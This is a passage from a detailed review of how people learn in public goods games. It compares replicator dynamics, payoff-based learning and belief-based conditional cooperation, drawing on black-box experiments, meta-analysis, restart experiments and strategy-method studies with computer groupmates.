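Suppose two such learners each cooperate with probability 0.5, α is 0.1, and we divide the usual payoffs by 5. Mutual cooperation raises a player's probability of cooperating by 0.03. Being exploited earns her nothing, so the probability stays the same. Exploiting her partner lowers it by 0.05, and mutual defection lowers it by 0.01. The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average change is −0.0075. The formula gives the same result, since 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.0075.

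Börgers and Sarin proved that as the learner's steps become very small, its whole path converges to that of the replicator equation. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) gives the two-player version, in which each player corresponds to a separate population. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) describes how computer scientists have extended this link to other learning algorithms and more complex games.

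If the replicator equation fits the average contributions in an experiment, the fit is therefore no reason to prefer copying to private learning. Such a fit may not distinguish belief learning from reinforcement learning either. *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) compares stochastic fictitious play, in which belief learners choose with some randomness, with reinforcement learning that includes experimentation. The expected motion of both is a modified replicator equation, and the main identifiable difference is that belief learners learn faster.

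### Where the equivalence stops

The result describes average behavior when learning steps are small, but real players are individuals who may take large steps. Even with small steps, a single simulated run in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) is visibly noisy compared with the smooth replicator flow for Hawk-Dove. In the prisoner's dilemma, chance can replace defection with permanent cooperation, an outcome the replicator equation does not allow. If the two learners in the example use α = 1, the probability that both cooperate in every round forever is about 12 percent. With α = 0.1, it is about three in a billion.

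The approximation also does not hold indefinitely. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out that a Cross learner stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1. Given enough time, two identical learners can therefore end up with different habits by chance, although the equation predicts the same behavior for both.

Another problem is that the derivation measures an action's value only by its payoff in the current round. If players care about later rounds and cooperating now makes a partner cooperate later, that payoff understates the value of cooperating. Most of the work connecting learning to the replicator equation concerns one-shot games, where this problem doesn't arise.

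For the predictions to match, there must also be no outcome that disappoints the learner. In the example from Izquierdo and colleagues, mutual defection was disappointing and cooperation tended towards 37 percent, whereas the replicator equation predicts no cooperation for the same game.

Conditional strategies such as tit-for-tat need a different version of the model, because *p*ᵢ is the probability of a single action, not of a rule for choosing actions. One could instead define *p*ᵢ as the probability of using tit-for-tat throughout a supergame and update it afterwards from the total payoff. But a player would then learn only once per supergame, so the model could not explain changes between rounds.

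### Comparing the equation with experiments

Miller and Andreoni estimated no parameters when they compared their simulations with published results. Their version of the replicator equation multiplies a strategy's share each round by the ratio of its payoff to the average payoff. Suppose players have 20 tokens and contribute 10 on average. In groups of four with an MPCR of 0.4, the average payoff is 26 and a free rider earns 36, so the share of free riders grows by 38 percent. If the MPCR is 0.75 instead, the average payoff is 40 and a free rider earns 50, so the share grows by 25 percent. In groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.3, it grows by only 8 percent.

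The model therefore predicts a slower decline when the MPCR is higher and when groups are larger. Isaac, Walker and Arlington Williams had found both effects in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. The effect of group size was puzzling to anyone who expected more free riding in large groups.

However, these successes depend on dividing by the average payoff. In the standard replicator equation, only the difference between payoffs matters. A free rider earns 10 tokens more than average in all three examples, so cooperation would fall equally fast in each. Miller and Andreoni justify the division by suggesting that people respond to percentages, which is plausible but an assumption about psychology.

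Miller and Andreoni's model also wrongly predicts that contributions will fall at the same rate in any two groups with the same product of MPCR and group size. In experiments, they fall more slowly in the smaller group, which has the higher MPCR. Miller and Andreoni suggest that people in small groups meet fewer kinds of strategy and so adjust more slowly.

A simpler explanation is possible if we count what a player gets back from her own contribution, which their formula ignores by giving every strategy the same return from the fund. A token then costs her 1 minus the MPCR, which is 0.25 in a group of four with an MPCR of 0.75 and 0.7 in a group of ten with an MPCR of 0.3. Private learners should therefore take longer to stop contributing in the smaller group. If anything, this explanation predicts too large a difference, since it makes the incentive to stop almost three times weaker in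 the smaller group, and Miller and Andreoni describe the observed difference as persistent but not vast.

This cost also distinguishes private learning from copying. Within a group, someone who contributes one token less than her groupmate earns exactly one token more, whatever the MPCR. A player who copies groupmates who earn more would therefore see the same advantage to free riding at every MPCR, whereas a player learning from her own payoffs would see a smaller advantage when the MPCR is higher. In the 1984 experiment, contributions stayed almost flat at an MPCR of 0.75, which fits private learning better, though people might also be more willing to give when it costs them less.

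Cheung and Friedman (1998), in *A comparison of learning and replicator dynamics using experimental data*, estimated parameters from more than 100 runs of two-player, two-action games. The runs came from 18 sessions with 8 to 16 players each, and every run lasted at least ten periods. To give the replicator model a fair chance, they left differences between players and treatments out of the belief-learning model, even though they knew these differences were highly significant. Belief learning still predicted behaviour slightly better when all players belonged to one population, and much better when there were two.

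Each of these games had a single equilibrium in which both actions remain in use, so a player's best action depended on what she expected others to do. None was a prisoner's dilemma, and forecasts matter much less in social dilemmas, so this result does little to explain why contributions decline.

Wang, Couto and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, compared evolutionary models with the choices of 558 people in a threshold public goods game. Each person played 20 rounds with one partner and then 20 with another. Both partners received a reward if their combined contributions reached a threshold, which they could meet by each giving half their endowment. In some treatments one partner had two or three times the other's endowment, and in others one partner's contributions counted two or three times as much as the other's.

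About 90 percent of pairs reached the threshold when the partners were equal or differed only in productivity, and most of these pairs settled on giving half each. The researchers tested replicator dynamics, best-response dynamics, a birth-death process and introspection dynamics, in which a player compares her payoff with what a random alternative would have earned. None of the models predicted behavior well when started from equal or random shares of all strategies. With equal shares, for instance, the replicator equation predicted no contributions in three treatments and, in the other two, that the more productive partner would make all the contributions.

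The researchers then started the models from people's actual first-round choices. The replicator equation now predicted the most common final outcome in all five treatments, and the other models improved greatly. Much of the predictive power came from knowing where people began, and the comparison gave little reason to prefer one process over another. Starting points matter especially in this game because it has many equilibria. The process can also matter in such games. *Basins of Attraction* shows that replicator and best-response dynamics can almost always reach different equilibria from the same start if the game includes certain misleading actions. An ordinary public goods game has only one equilibrium, and all these processes lead towards it.

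### Selection among one person's ideas

Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard took the evolutionary analogy inside a single player. In their model, Individual Evolutionary Learning, each player has her own collection of possible contributions, which may include many copies of the same amount. Anufriev, Duffy and Panchenko (2024), in *Individual evolutionary learning in repeated beauty contest games*, give 100 ideas as the standard size. After every round, the collection changes in two steps:

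1. Experimentation. Each idea has a 3.3 percent chance of being replaced by a new amount.
2. Replication. To fill each place in the new collection, the player draws two ideas at random and keeps the one that would have earned more in the last round.

She then chooses an idea to play, favouring those that would have earned more. Nothing passes from one player to another, so this is individual learning, even though it uses mutation and selection. She has to work out what her unused ideas would have earned, so it is not payoff-based learning.

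Individual Evolutionary Learning was designed for games with many possible actions. A simple reinforcement learner has to try an amount before she can learn anything about it, whereas a player in this model can evaluate all 100 of her ideas after one round. Arifovic and Ledyard (2004), in *Scaling Up Learning Models in Public Good Games*, compared the two models in games that use taxes to overcome free riding. Reinforcement learning matched human behaviour poorly, and Individual Evolutionary Learning did significantly better. EWA also did well, but only when players had few amounts to choose from.

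In an ordinary public goods game, a selfish version of the model would lower its contributions far faster than people do. A lower contribution would always have earned more, so replication keeps the lower of any two ideas. If a large collection of ideas starts evenly spread over the endowment, the average idea falls from 50 percent of the endowment to 33, 20, 11 and 6 percent in four rounds, ignoring experimentation.

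In *Individual evolutionary learning, other-regarding preferences, and the voluntary contributions mechanism*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2012) therefore let players differ in how much they care about others. In the version that Boosey (2013) describes, a player values the group's average payoff as well as her own, and dislikes earning less than average. Some players then free ride and some always contribute, while those in between tend to match the others. Conditional cooperation, contributing more when others do, thus emerges from preferences and learning without being a fixed type. Arifovic and Ledyard report that the model reproduces five regularities, including the restart effect, a jump in contributions when the experimenter restarts the game. But selection among ideas doesn't explain this success alone, because it also depends heavily on the preferences.

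### Observations that can separate the accounts

| Observation | If people copy higher earners | If people learn from their own payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter hides other people's payoffs | Copying has nothing to work on | Nothing changes |
| Players keep the same neighbours | Clusters of cooperators can grow | Neighbours matter only through the player's own payoff |
| A player starts cooperating when everyone she can see has defected | This must be exploration | Low payoffs may have driven her away from defecting |
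| Two players see the same last round but have different histories | They behave alike | They may behave differently |
| Players do not know that others exist | Copying cannot cause a decline | Contributions still decline |

Information about other players can change behavior for reasons other than copying. Boosey arranged groups of six in a circle and found slightly lower contributions when players saw others' average payoff than when they saw the average contribution. Averages don't reveal which individual earned most, so he attributes the difference to players' preferences. In Duffy and Hopkins's market-entry experiment, players approached equilibrium much sooner when they could see every opponent's choice. With minimal information, they needed close to 100 periods. Existing learning models predicted no such difference, so they may be missing ways people use what they see.

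Random exploration can outweigh selection if there is enough of it. If players often switch to actions that none of their neighbours took, a cluster of cooperators may break up before anyone copies it. Experimenters who show players their neighbours' actions and payoffs can count these switches directly. But some switches that would count as random in a model of copying may be responses to a player's own earlier payoffs, so the analysis has to include each player's history.

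A black-box treatment avoids many of these complications by hiding the other players. Participants cannot copy others, feel exploited by them or try to encourage them to cooperate. If their contributions still decline as quickly as in an ordinary public goods game, learning from one's own payoffs is enough to produce the decline.

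## Do people learn from their own payoffs to stop contributing?

Contributions in a black box decline, in some games about as quickly as in an ordinary public goods game. Economists still disagree about how much learning from one's own payoffs explains the decline in ordinary games.

According to the confused-learner hypothesis, many people contribute at first because they are uncertain or mistaken about what it costs them. They give less as they notice how their contributions affect their earnings. They want money for themselves throughout, and only their understanding of how to get it changes. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) describe the early contributions under this hypothesis as a mixture of noise and confusion. The main rival explanation is that people are willing to cooperate if others do, and give less when their groupmates disappoint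 them.

The standard game makes these explanations hard to tell apart. A selfish player should contribute nothing, so her only possible mistake is to contribute, which looks like generosity. The usual feedback adds to the problem because generous groupmates raise a player's payoff. If she gives more after a good round, she may be returning their generosity or just repeating what seemed to earn her more.

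### Hiding the other players

Black-box experiments remove the social motives from a public goods game but keep its payoffs. *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) describes the first experiment in detail. In each round a player received 40 coins, which she could keep or put into the box. The instructions said that a mathematical function with a random component would determine how many coins she got back for those she put in. She was actually playing a public goods game, and the "random component" was the contributions of three other people.

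The computer sorted 236 participants into new groups of four every round. Each participant played two black-box games of 20 rounds and two more games in one of two open versions. In the standard version, players knew the rules and saw what their groupmates contributed. In the enhanced version, they also saw what their groupmates earned. The MPCR was 0.4 in one game of each pair and 1.6 in the other.

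In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) report that, at the lower return, average contributions started at 40 to 50 percent and ended at about 15 percent in both the black box and the standard game. In the last round of both, most people gave nothing and about 4 percent still gave everything. Burton-Chellew and West concede that this similarity doesn't prove that people in the standard game were learning from their payoffs. But they argue that the average curve gives no grounds for rejecting that explanation, unless one assumes that players understood the game perfectly and the resemblance is a coincidence.

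But the black box keeps every player ignorant of the rules, whereas players in the standard game have read them and should have less to learn. If half of them understood the payoffs from the start, payoff-based learning could produce only about half of the decline in contributions, and something else would have to produce the rest. So the black box is better evidence that learning can reduce contributions than it is of how much learning reduces them in the standard game.

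### Which rule fits individual choices?

Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, therefore turned to individual choices in the same experiment. They compared three behavioural rules, which differ in what a player counts as success. The rule based on a player's own earnings is a form of directional learning. Burton-Chellew gave the results for each version of the game in an article for a general audience, PsyPost's *Does behavioral economics show people are altruistic or just confused?* (2015):

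| What the player counts as success | Black box | Standard | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher earnings for herself | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| Higher earnings for her groupmates | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| More cooperative groupmates | Not significant | Significant | Not significant |

The third row shows that people responded to their groupmates' contributions in the standard game, as conditional cooperators would, but not when they could also see what their groupmates earned. Someone who understands the game can work out those earnings anyway. Burton-Chellew concludes that players in the standard game were copying others because they were unsure what to do, and stopped when the costs became clearer. Alternatively, players who understand the rules may still react differently when the screen lists how much the free riders made.

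Nax and colleagues found that black-box players kept the same contribution 23 percent of the time after their earnings fell, compared with 33 percent after their earnings held steady or rose. When they did change their contribution, they moved it by an average of 11.4 coins after a fall and 9.2 otherwise. They were also more likely to return to their previous contribution if changing it had lowered their earnings. The same patterns appeared in the standard and enhanced games, so people who know the rules still react to whether their own earnings have just risen or fallen.

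The evidence on direction is weaker. In the black box, players who had raised their contribution then lowered it by 6.5 coins on average if their earnings had fallen, but by only 1.6 if they had not. Players who had cut their contribution then raised it by 5.5 coins if their earnings had fallen and by 2.5 otherwise. In other words, people tended to drift back even after a successful change, only less so. In the standard and enhanced games, whether a cut had paid off made no significant difference to the next change. A directional learner should go on cutting after a cut that paid, and this is the step that would take her towards zero. (The estimate combines games with both returns, and with an MPCR of 1.6 a cut never pays in itself.)

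### How much of her payoff does a player control?

If people learn from their payoffs, they should learn faster when payoffs are more informative. Burton-Chellew and West turned this idea into a measure that depends only on the group size *N* and the MPCR.

Let the endowment be 1. By moving from contributing nothing to contributing everything, a player loses 1 and gets back the MPCR, so she can change her own payoff by |1 − MPCR|. Each groupmate can change it by the MPCR, and she has *N* − 1 groupmates, so together they can change it by MPCR(*N* − 1). Her influence is her own share of the total range:

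influence = |1 − MPCR| / (|1 − MPCR| + MPCR(*N* − 1)).

In the Zurich game, with four players and an MPCR of 0.4, this is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. The 0.6 corresponds to the 12 tokens that depend on the player's own choice, and the 1.2 to the 24 that depend on the other players' choices.

The table gives three further cases. To show how misleading a single round can be, the last column gives the chance that a player's payoff rises when she cuts her contribution by half of her endowment. The calculation assumes that her groupmates contribute random amounts in every round.

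| Group size | MPCR | Range she controls | Range others control | Influence | Chance that her payoff rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 90% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.12 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.11 | 58% |

A player in these games always earns more by contributing less. In the first case, her payoffs will nearly always show her this, but in the last case they will do so only slightly more than half the time. The confused-learner hypothesis therefore predicts that contributions fall more slowly in larger groups and when the MPCR is higher.

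Influence is a rough measure because it is based on the extreme case in which all the groupmates change their contributions together. When they choose independently, their changes partly cancel out. This is why a group of twelve is less confusing than a group of three with a high MPCR, even though the two have almost the same influence. Burton-Chellew and West also simulated players who tried 11 different contributions against random groupmates, 10,000 times for each combination of group size and MPCR, and recorded the average correlation between contributions and payoffs. This correlation was more negative when influence was higher.

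The measure also helps explain the case that Miller and Andreoni's replicator model got wrong. A player's influence is 0.10 in a group of four with an MPCR of 0.75 and 0.21 in a group of ten with an MPCR of 0.3. A payoff-based learner should therefore take longer to stop contributing in the smaller group, as people do.

### Three black boxes

To test the prediction on people, Burton-Chellew and West ran the three games in the table as black boxes in Oxford in 2019. The 216 participants had 20 coins in each of 16 rounds and stayed in the same group throughout. Everyone played all three boxes, but the analysis covers only each person's first, which leaves 72 people for each game. Afterwards the experimenters asked what the study had been about. At most five people mentioned anything social, and 57 percent wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing.

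In the groups of three with an MPCR of 0.4, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent. In the other two games, contributions ended at just over 50 percent, which suggests that on average people had learned nothing. People were randomly assigned to their first game, so differences between the people in each group are very unlikely to explain the result. Fairness and generosity can't explain it either, because these players didn't know that their choices affected anyone else.

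The participants were changing each other's payoffs while they learned. In their 2022 experiment, Burton-Chellew and West replaced the hidden groupmates with computers that contributed random amounts. Contributions fell at a rate that did not differ significantly from the original in any of the three games. In the easiest game, the last contribution averaged 4.7 coins with computers and 3.0 with hidden people. Players can therefore learn to contribute less even when their groupmates never change their behaviour, although the gap suggests that people learning together may also lower each other's contributions somewhat.

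They also extended the two difficult games to 40 rounds:

| Game | Last contribution after 16 rounds | Last contribution after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 players, MPCR 0.8 | 9.4 coins | 6.2 coins |
| 12 players, MPCR 0.4 | 9.7 coins | 5.4 coins |

When people were asked afterwards for the best number of coins to put in, their average answer was about 8 or 9 after the short games and about 4 after the long ones. So they do learn in difficult conditions, but too slowly for most experiments to show it. If contributions to a public goods game hold steady for ten or sixteen rounds, people may be committed to cooperating, or they may not have learned yet that contributing costs them money.

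### The record of published games

Burton-Chellew and West then checked whether influence predicts the decline in ordinary public goods games. They used 237 games from 129 studies with 17,940 participants. Group sizes ranged from 2 to 100 and MPCRs from 0.02 to 0.8. They left out games with punishment, communication or unequal players, and games of fewer than five rounds.

Contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points a round, and they fell faster where players had more influence. The analysis controlled for the number of rounds, whether players knew which round was the last, whether groups stayed together, and what feedback players received. Influence predicted the decline better than group size and MPCR entered separately, and the simulated correlations predicted it better still. This is the expected order if the informativeness of payoffs is the real cause, since the correlations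 measure informativeness more directly.

In 27 of the games, players could see each groupmate's contribution and payoff. Contributions generally fell faster in these games, and influence no longer had a significant effect. Burton-Chellew and West attribute this to players learning from others. However noisy their own payoffs are, players can see in every round that whoever gave less earned more. They could then copy the top earner or realise how the game works. The explanation fits well, but 27 games is a small number, and seeing a free rider's earnings might also annoy players who already understood the game and lead them to give less.

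Burton-Chellew and West tested several ways that generous players could produce the same differences between games. If cooperators react to unequal contributions, or to absolute differences in payoffs, neither group size nor the MPCR should matter, since neither changes those differences. If cooperators care about differences relative to the average payoff, a larger multiplier should slow the decline. Cooperators might also be more patient with free riders when the fund does more good, which Burton-Chellew and West defined in four ways, including the total benefit to everyone else. None of these versions predicted the decline nearly as well as influence did.

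They also compared all 14 possible combinations of group size, MPCR and round, whether or not a theory supported them. The best-fitting combination had separate effects of group size and MPCR on the rate of decline, which is roughly what the confused-learner hypothesis predicts.

Burton-Chellew and West formulated all the rival theories themselves, and people who hold those theories might have formulated them differently. One important assumption was that the proportions of conditional cooperators and free riders are the same at every group size and MPCR. But a player loses 0.7 of each token contributed when the MPCR is 0.3 and only 0.2 when it is 0.8, so the same person might well be a free rider in the first game and a conditional cooperator in the second. Contributions would then fall more slowly at a high MPCR even if no one was confused. Burton-Chellew and West reply that stable social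 types would mean very little if the types changed with every game. That is a fair complaint about the theory, but it doesn't show that people are that stable.

The data are also group averages from separate studies, many of them read off published graphs. They can show that contributions fall faster in some kinds of game, but not whether individual people stopped contributing because they learned from their own payoffs.

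### Games in which contributing pays

When the MPCR is above 1, a contributor gets back more than she puts in. Selfish and generous players should both contribute everything from the first round, so researchers can use this game to distinguish confusion from generosity.

Burton-Chellew and West found ten such games, with 255 participants. People contributed about 66 percent on average at the start. Contributions then rose slightly, and faster where players had more influence. This is roughly what we would expect from confused learners, because influence is very low in these games, between 0.05 and 0.11. In the 2013 experiment, a player lost 0.6 coins for each coin she contributed at an MPCR of 0.4 and gained 0.6 at an MPCR of 1.6. She therefore had as much to gain from learning the best choice in both games, but at the higher MPCR her groupmates' contributions affected her payoff four times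 as much, and her influence was 0.11 instead of 0.33. Nax and colleagues found that behaviour came closer to the selfish optimum at the lower MPCR. At the higher one, some people learned to contribute everything and others never did.

Burton-Chellew and West suggest another reason for slow learning here. Contributing too little reduces profit but never causes a loss, and people may notice losses more.

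Some players may hold back because they want to beat the others, not because they are confused. Even when contributing pays, a player who keeps a coin ends up one coin further ahead of her groupmates. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West found that any social preferences in their data were more anti-social than pro-social. Competitive players would not support the theory that people contribute out of fairness or kindness, but they would mean that people are less confused than the 66 percent starting level suggests.

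### Changing only the feedback

A common objection to the black box is that people who don't know they are in a public goods game may behave differently from people who do. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) avoided this problem by giving 616 people in Lausanne the full rules of the Zurich game and varying only what they saw after each round. Groups of four stayed together for nine rounds.

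Players who saw only their own earnings cut their contributions from 49 to 18 percent, or 3.6 points a round. Players who saw only their groupmates' contributions went from 47 to 29 percent, or 1.9 points a round. Showing earnings alongside groupmates' contributions made the decline 1.5 points a round faster. Anyone who fully understood the rules could have calculated her earnings from those contributions, so being shown her earnings should have made no difference to her.

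This is probably the best evidence that payoffs matter in the ordinary game, since everyone knew the rules and knew about the other players. It is weaker evidence that other people's behaviour hardly matters. Contributions did not fall significantly faster among people who saw their groupmates' contributions than among people who got no feedback. But only 21 groups got no feedback, and the margin of error is wide enough to allow an effect of about 2 points a round, nearly as large as the average decline in the published games. Contributions also fell somewhat in the groups without feedback, where players could neither learn from their payoffs nor react to their groupmates' behaviour. These players may have thought the game over again between rounds.

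### How much of the decline is learning?

Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2013), in *Confusion and learning in the voluntary contributions game*, also compared a public goods game with limited information to a standard version, but their conclusion was much less favourable to the learning explanation. They found that simple learning could not generate the dynamics that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators, and concluded that cooperation and its decline are not purely a product of confusion and learning. They also questioned the common claim that confusion makes people look more cooperative than they are. Confusion can also make people look less cooperative, for example if someone who would willingly give 15 tokens misunderstands the game and gives 10.

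In the earlier version of their study, *Confusion and Reinforcement Learning in Experimental Public Good Games* (2009), Bayer and colleagues found, as Burton-Chellew and West did with their black box, that reinforcement learning led to dynamics similar to those of standard games. But when they looked more closely at individuals, they estimated that learning accounted for only 41 percent of the decline in the standard game, which makes the disagreement look smaller.

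Burton-Chellew and West asked whether ignorant players produce the same average curve as informed ones, and whether the curve gets steeper when payoffs are easier to read. Bayer and colleagues used similar data to ask whether learning is enough to explain what informed players do. Their question is closer to the one at issue, because informed and ignorant players can have the same average for different reasons. But a figure like 41 percent depends on the learning rule used, and a rule that described people better might account for more. Burton-Chellew and West's evidence doesn't depend on the choice of rule, and it covers many group sizes and returns.

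In the Lausanne experiment, contributions fell by about 3.4 points a round when players saw both their groupmates' contributions and their own earnings, and by 1.9 when they saw only the contributions. Displaying earnings therefore accounted for a little under half of the decline, close to Bayer and colleagues' estimate. The comparison is rough because the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Some players who saw only contributions may have worked out their earnings and learned from them, in which case the true share is higher. But both estimates allow for a second cause about as large as learning from payoffs, and the obvious candidate is what players come to expect of each other.

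## Do beliefs about others, rather than payoffs, explain the fall in contributions?

A player who understands the payoffs from the start may still give less each round because she comes to expect less from her groupmates. James Andreoni suggested this kind of process in 1995 when he attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness".

To tell this process apart from payoff-based learning, an experimenter needs to know how much each player expects the others to contribute, and how much that player would give at every level of contribution by the others.

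### Measuring preferences and beliefs separately

Fischbacher and Gächter measured both. Each of their 140 participants played the Zurich game in two forms. In one form, a player first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much she would give for each whole-number average contribution by her three groupmates, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, the table determined the contribution of one randomly chosen member, and the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Any line of the table could therefore affect a player's earnings, so she had a reason to answer truthfully. This procedure, the strategy method, shows how a player would respond to others without requiring her to guess what they will do.

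The second form was the ten rounds with reshuffled groups. In each round, players also estimated their groupmates' average contribution and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Nobody could begin until everyone had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs.

In their tables, 55 percent of the players gave more when others gave more, and 23 percent entered zero on every line. Another 12 percent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and the remaining 10 percent fitted none of these patterns. Averaged over everybody, the tables come close to

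contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution.

If the others give 10 tokens, the average player is willing to give about 5.2.

Players' estimates of each other followed a simple rule too:

new belief = 0.118 + 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × old belief.

A player who expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would expect 8.3 next time, which is less than halfway towards what she saw.

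In the ten rounds, people gave more than their tables implied, especially early on. Their contributions were close to 0.242 times the amount in their table plus 0.666 times their belief, minus 0.473. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some players were trying to raise others' expectations, even though the groups changed every round.

### How a small shortfall grows

Suppose each player expects the others to give what they gave in the previous round, and gives 90 percent of that herself. If contributions start at 10 tokens, they fall to 9 in the second round, 8.1 in the third and 3.9 in the tenth, even though no one free rides. If players fully matched what they expected from others, contributions would stay at 10.

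The Zurich estimates give the following average contributions, starting from 8 tokens as in the experiment. The last row assumes that players initially expect 10.

| Assumption | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players match what others gave last time | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Players follow the average table and expect the last round to repeat | 8 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
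| Players form beliefs and contribute according to the estimated equations | 8 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

Real contributions fell by 0.64 tokens a round, which takes them from 8 to about 2.2. The last row comes close to this decline because beliefs change slowly, which delays the collapse.

So changing beliefs don't start the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who updated their beliefs like real people but contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, and contributions hardly moved. Even on the least favourable reading of the estimates, such players would lower their contributions by only 14 percent over nine rounds. Contributions fall because people give less than they expect others to give, and beliefs then fall in response. Free riders speed up the decline but aren't necessary for it. When Fischbacher and Gächter replaced everyone with identical average players,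 contributions fell almost as before and levelled off only towards the end.

Two further results count against payoff-based learning in this experiment. First, with beliefs and tables in the regression, contributions fell by only 0.06 tokens a round, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If players were also learning that contributions cost them money, they should have given less in later rounds even when their expectations were the same. Second, half of the sessions did the ten rounds before the tables, and this experience made no significant difference to what people wrote in their tables.

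The first result is weaker than it looks, because its margin of error allows for an unexplained decline of about 0.2 tokens a round, almost a third of the total. Stated beliefs may also depend on what players learn about the payoffs. A player who has just realised that she earns more by keeping tokens may assume that others have realised it too, and so expect them to contribute less. In the regression, this effect of learning about payoffs would then be counted as an effect of beliefs about others.

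### The surprise restart

For many economists, the case against payoff-based learning began with an experiment at the University of Michigan. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, divided 70 economics students into groups of five and gave each student 50 tokens a round. The MPCR was 0.5. The 30 "Partners" stayed in the same group for ten rounds, while the computer reshuffled the 40 "Strangers" after every round. In the second of two runs, with 15 Partners and 20 Strangers, Andreoni then announced that they had finished early and had time for ten more rounds. (He could afford only three.)

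The Partners' average contribution jumped in round 11 to only 0.2 tokens below its round 1 level, and 6 of the 15 gave exactly what they had given in round 1. The Strangers' average rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 but fell to 5.3 by round 13.

A player who has learned that keeping tokens earns more should not forget it when more rounds are announced. Andreoni concluded that people mostly understood the incentives from the beginning and that learning explained little or none of the decline. Strategic planning didn't seem to explain it either. Only Partners could gain by encouraging their groupmates, yet they gave less than Strangers on average over the ten rounds. Rachel Croson later ran a similar experiment in which Partners gave more than Strangers. Andreoni and Croson compared the two experiments and found that the restart affected Partners more in both.

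But a simple model of belief learning can't explain the jump in contributions either. In the Zurich equation, a player's belief depends on her previous belief and on what she last saw. Announcing a new series changes neither, so contributions should keep falling. They would jump only if players expected others to treat the new series as a fresh start, or hoped to persuade them to. Andreoni suggested that groups may have been trying to re-establish a norm at the highest level they had reached. He also conceded that players might understand the incentives in a single round without having worked out what they imply for a series of rounds.

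Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, replicated the jump in contributions after a restart and then varied who could see or benefit from the contributions. The jump disappeared when contributions were invisible, so that no player could influence her groupmates. It remained when players knew that their groupmates were computers replicating human decisions, although the extra contributions helped nobody. In a preprint, Burton-Chellew adds that he could program the computers so that people's contributions rose towards the end of the game, reversing the usual pattern.

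He attributes the restart effect to a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. The first result fits selfish players who contribute to draw others in, but it fits kind players who hope to revive cooperation equally well, since neither has a reason to try when nobody can see them do it. The computer results are harder to reconcile with kindness, because people respond to what their groupmates do, as conditional cooperators would, even though matching contributions there only wastes money.

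Restarts also happen outside the laboratory. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026, *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. If a group did not repay its loan in full, every member lost access to further credit. The share of each monthly instalment that groups paid on time fell during a loan, rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points when a new loan began, and then fell again, faster with each new loan. After several loans, borrowers presumably knew the rules and each other, so Sabin and colleagues argue that neither kind of learning was the main cause of the decline. In interviews, borrowers described members who had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying".

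Fading motivation could also contribute to the decline in a laboratory, though ninety minutes leaves much less time for it. Unlike in a public goods game, a borrower can gain by paying when their share decides whether the group reaches full repayment, so borrowers could not simply learn that paying is a mistake. Staff also reminded the group of its responsibilities before each new loan, which Andreoni did not do.

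### Cooperating with computers

If people contribute out of concern for others, they should give nothing to a computer. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West tested this in 2016 by having people fill in the strategy-method table for computerised groupmates. They found conditional cooperators and free riders in about the same proportions as in earlier experiments with human groups. A similar study had the same result. However, the two studies had only 40 and 72 participants, and neither included its own human groups for comparison.

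*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) describes a much larger test in Lausanne, in which 845 people filled in the table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers that would contribute random amounts. They clicked a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group with the computer only.

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
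| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Only 7 percent cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as someone who understands the game and cares about fairness would. Another 9 percent gave nothing to either, and 65 percent cooperated conditionally with both. The layout of the table does not seem to be the main reason so many players gave money to computers. When the experimenters pre-filled every box with a zero, 70 percent of players still changed some of the zeros to give money to the computers.

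People might understand the payoffs but still contribute to computers out of habit, following a norm that does not apply there, because responding to generosity with generosity usually makes sense in ordinary life. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* acknowledges this possibility but replies that people could equally misapply the habit in a one-off game with anonymous strangers, so the tables would still not measure a considered preference.

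This is a serious problem for the claim that conditional cooperators are kind, but much less of a problem for the model of how contributions decline. The Zurich simulations depend on players matching only part of what others give. Players could do this out of fairness, habit or the mistaken belief that matching earns them more.

### How many players misunderstand the game?

An experiment in Munich tested whether a better explanation would reduce confusion. The experimenters told some of the 93 participants that contributing nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and explained why. They also warned them that someone who gives more than the others ends up with less. Participants then played ten rounds in groups of three, with an MPCR of 0.5. The explanation had no significant effect on the players' tables, beliefs or contributions.

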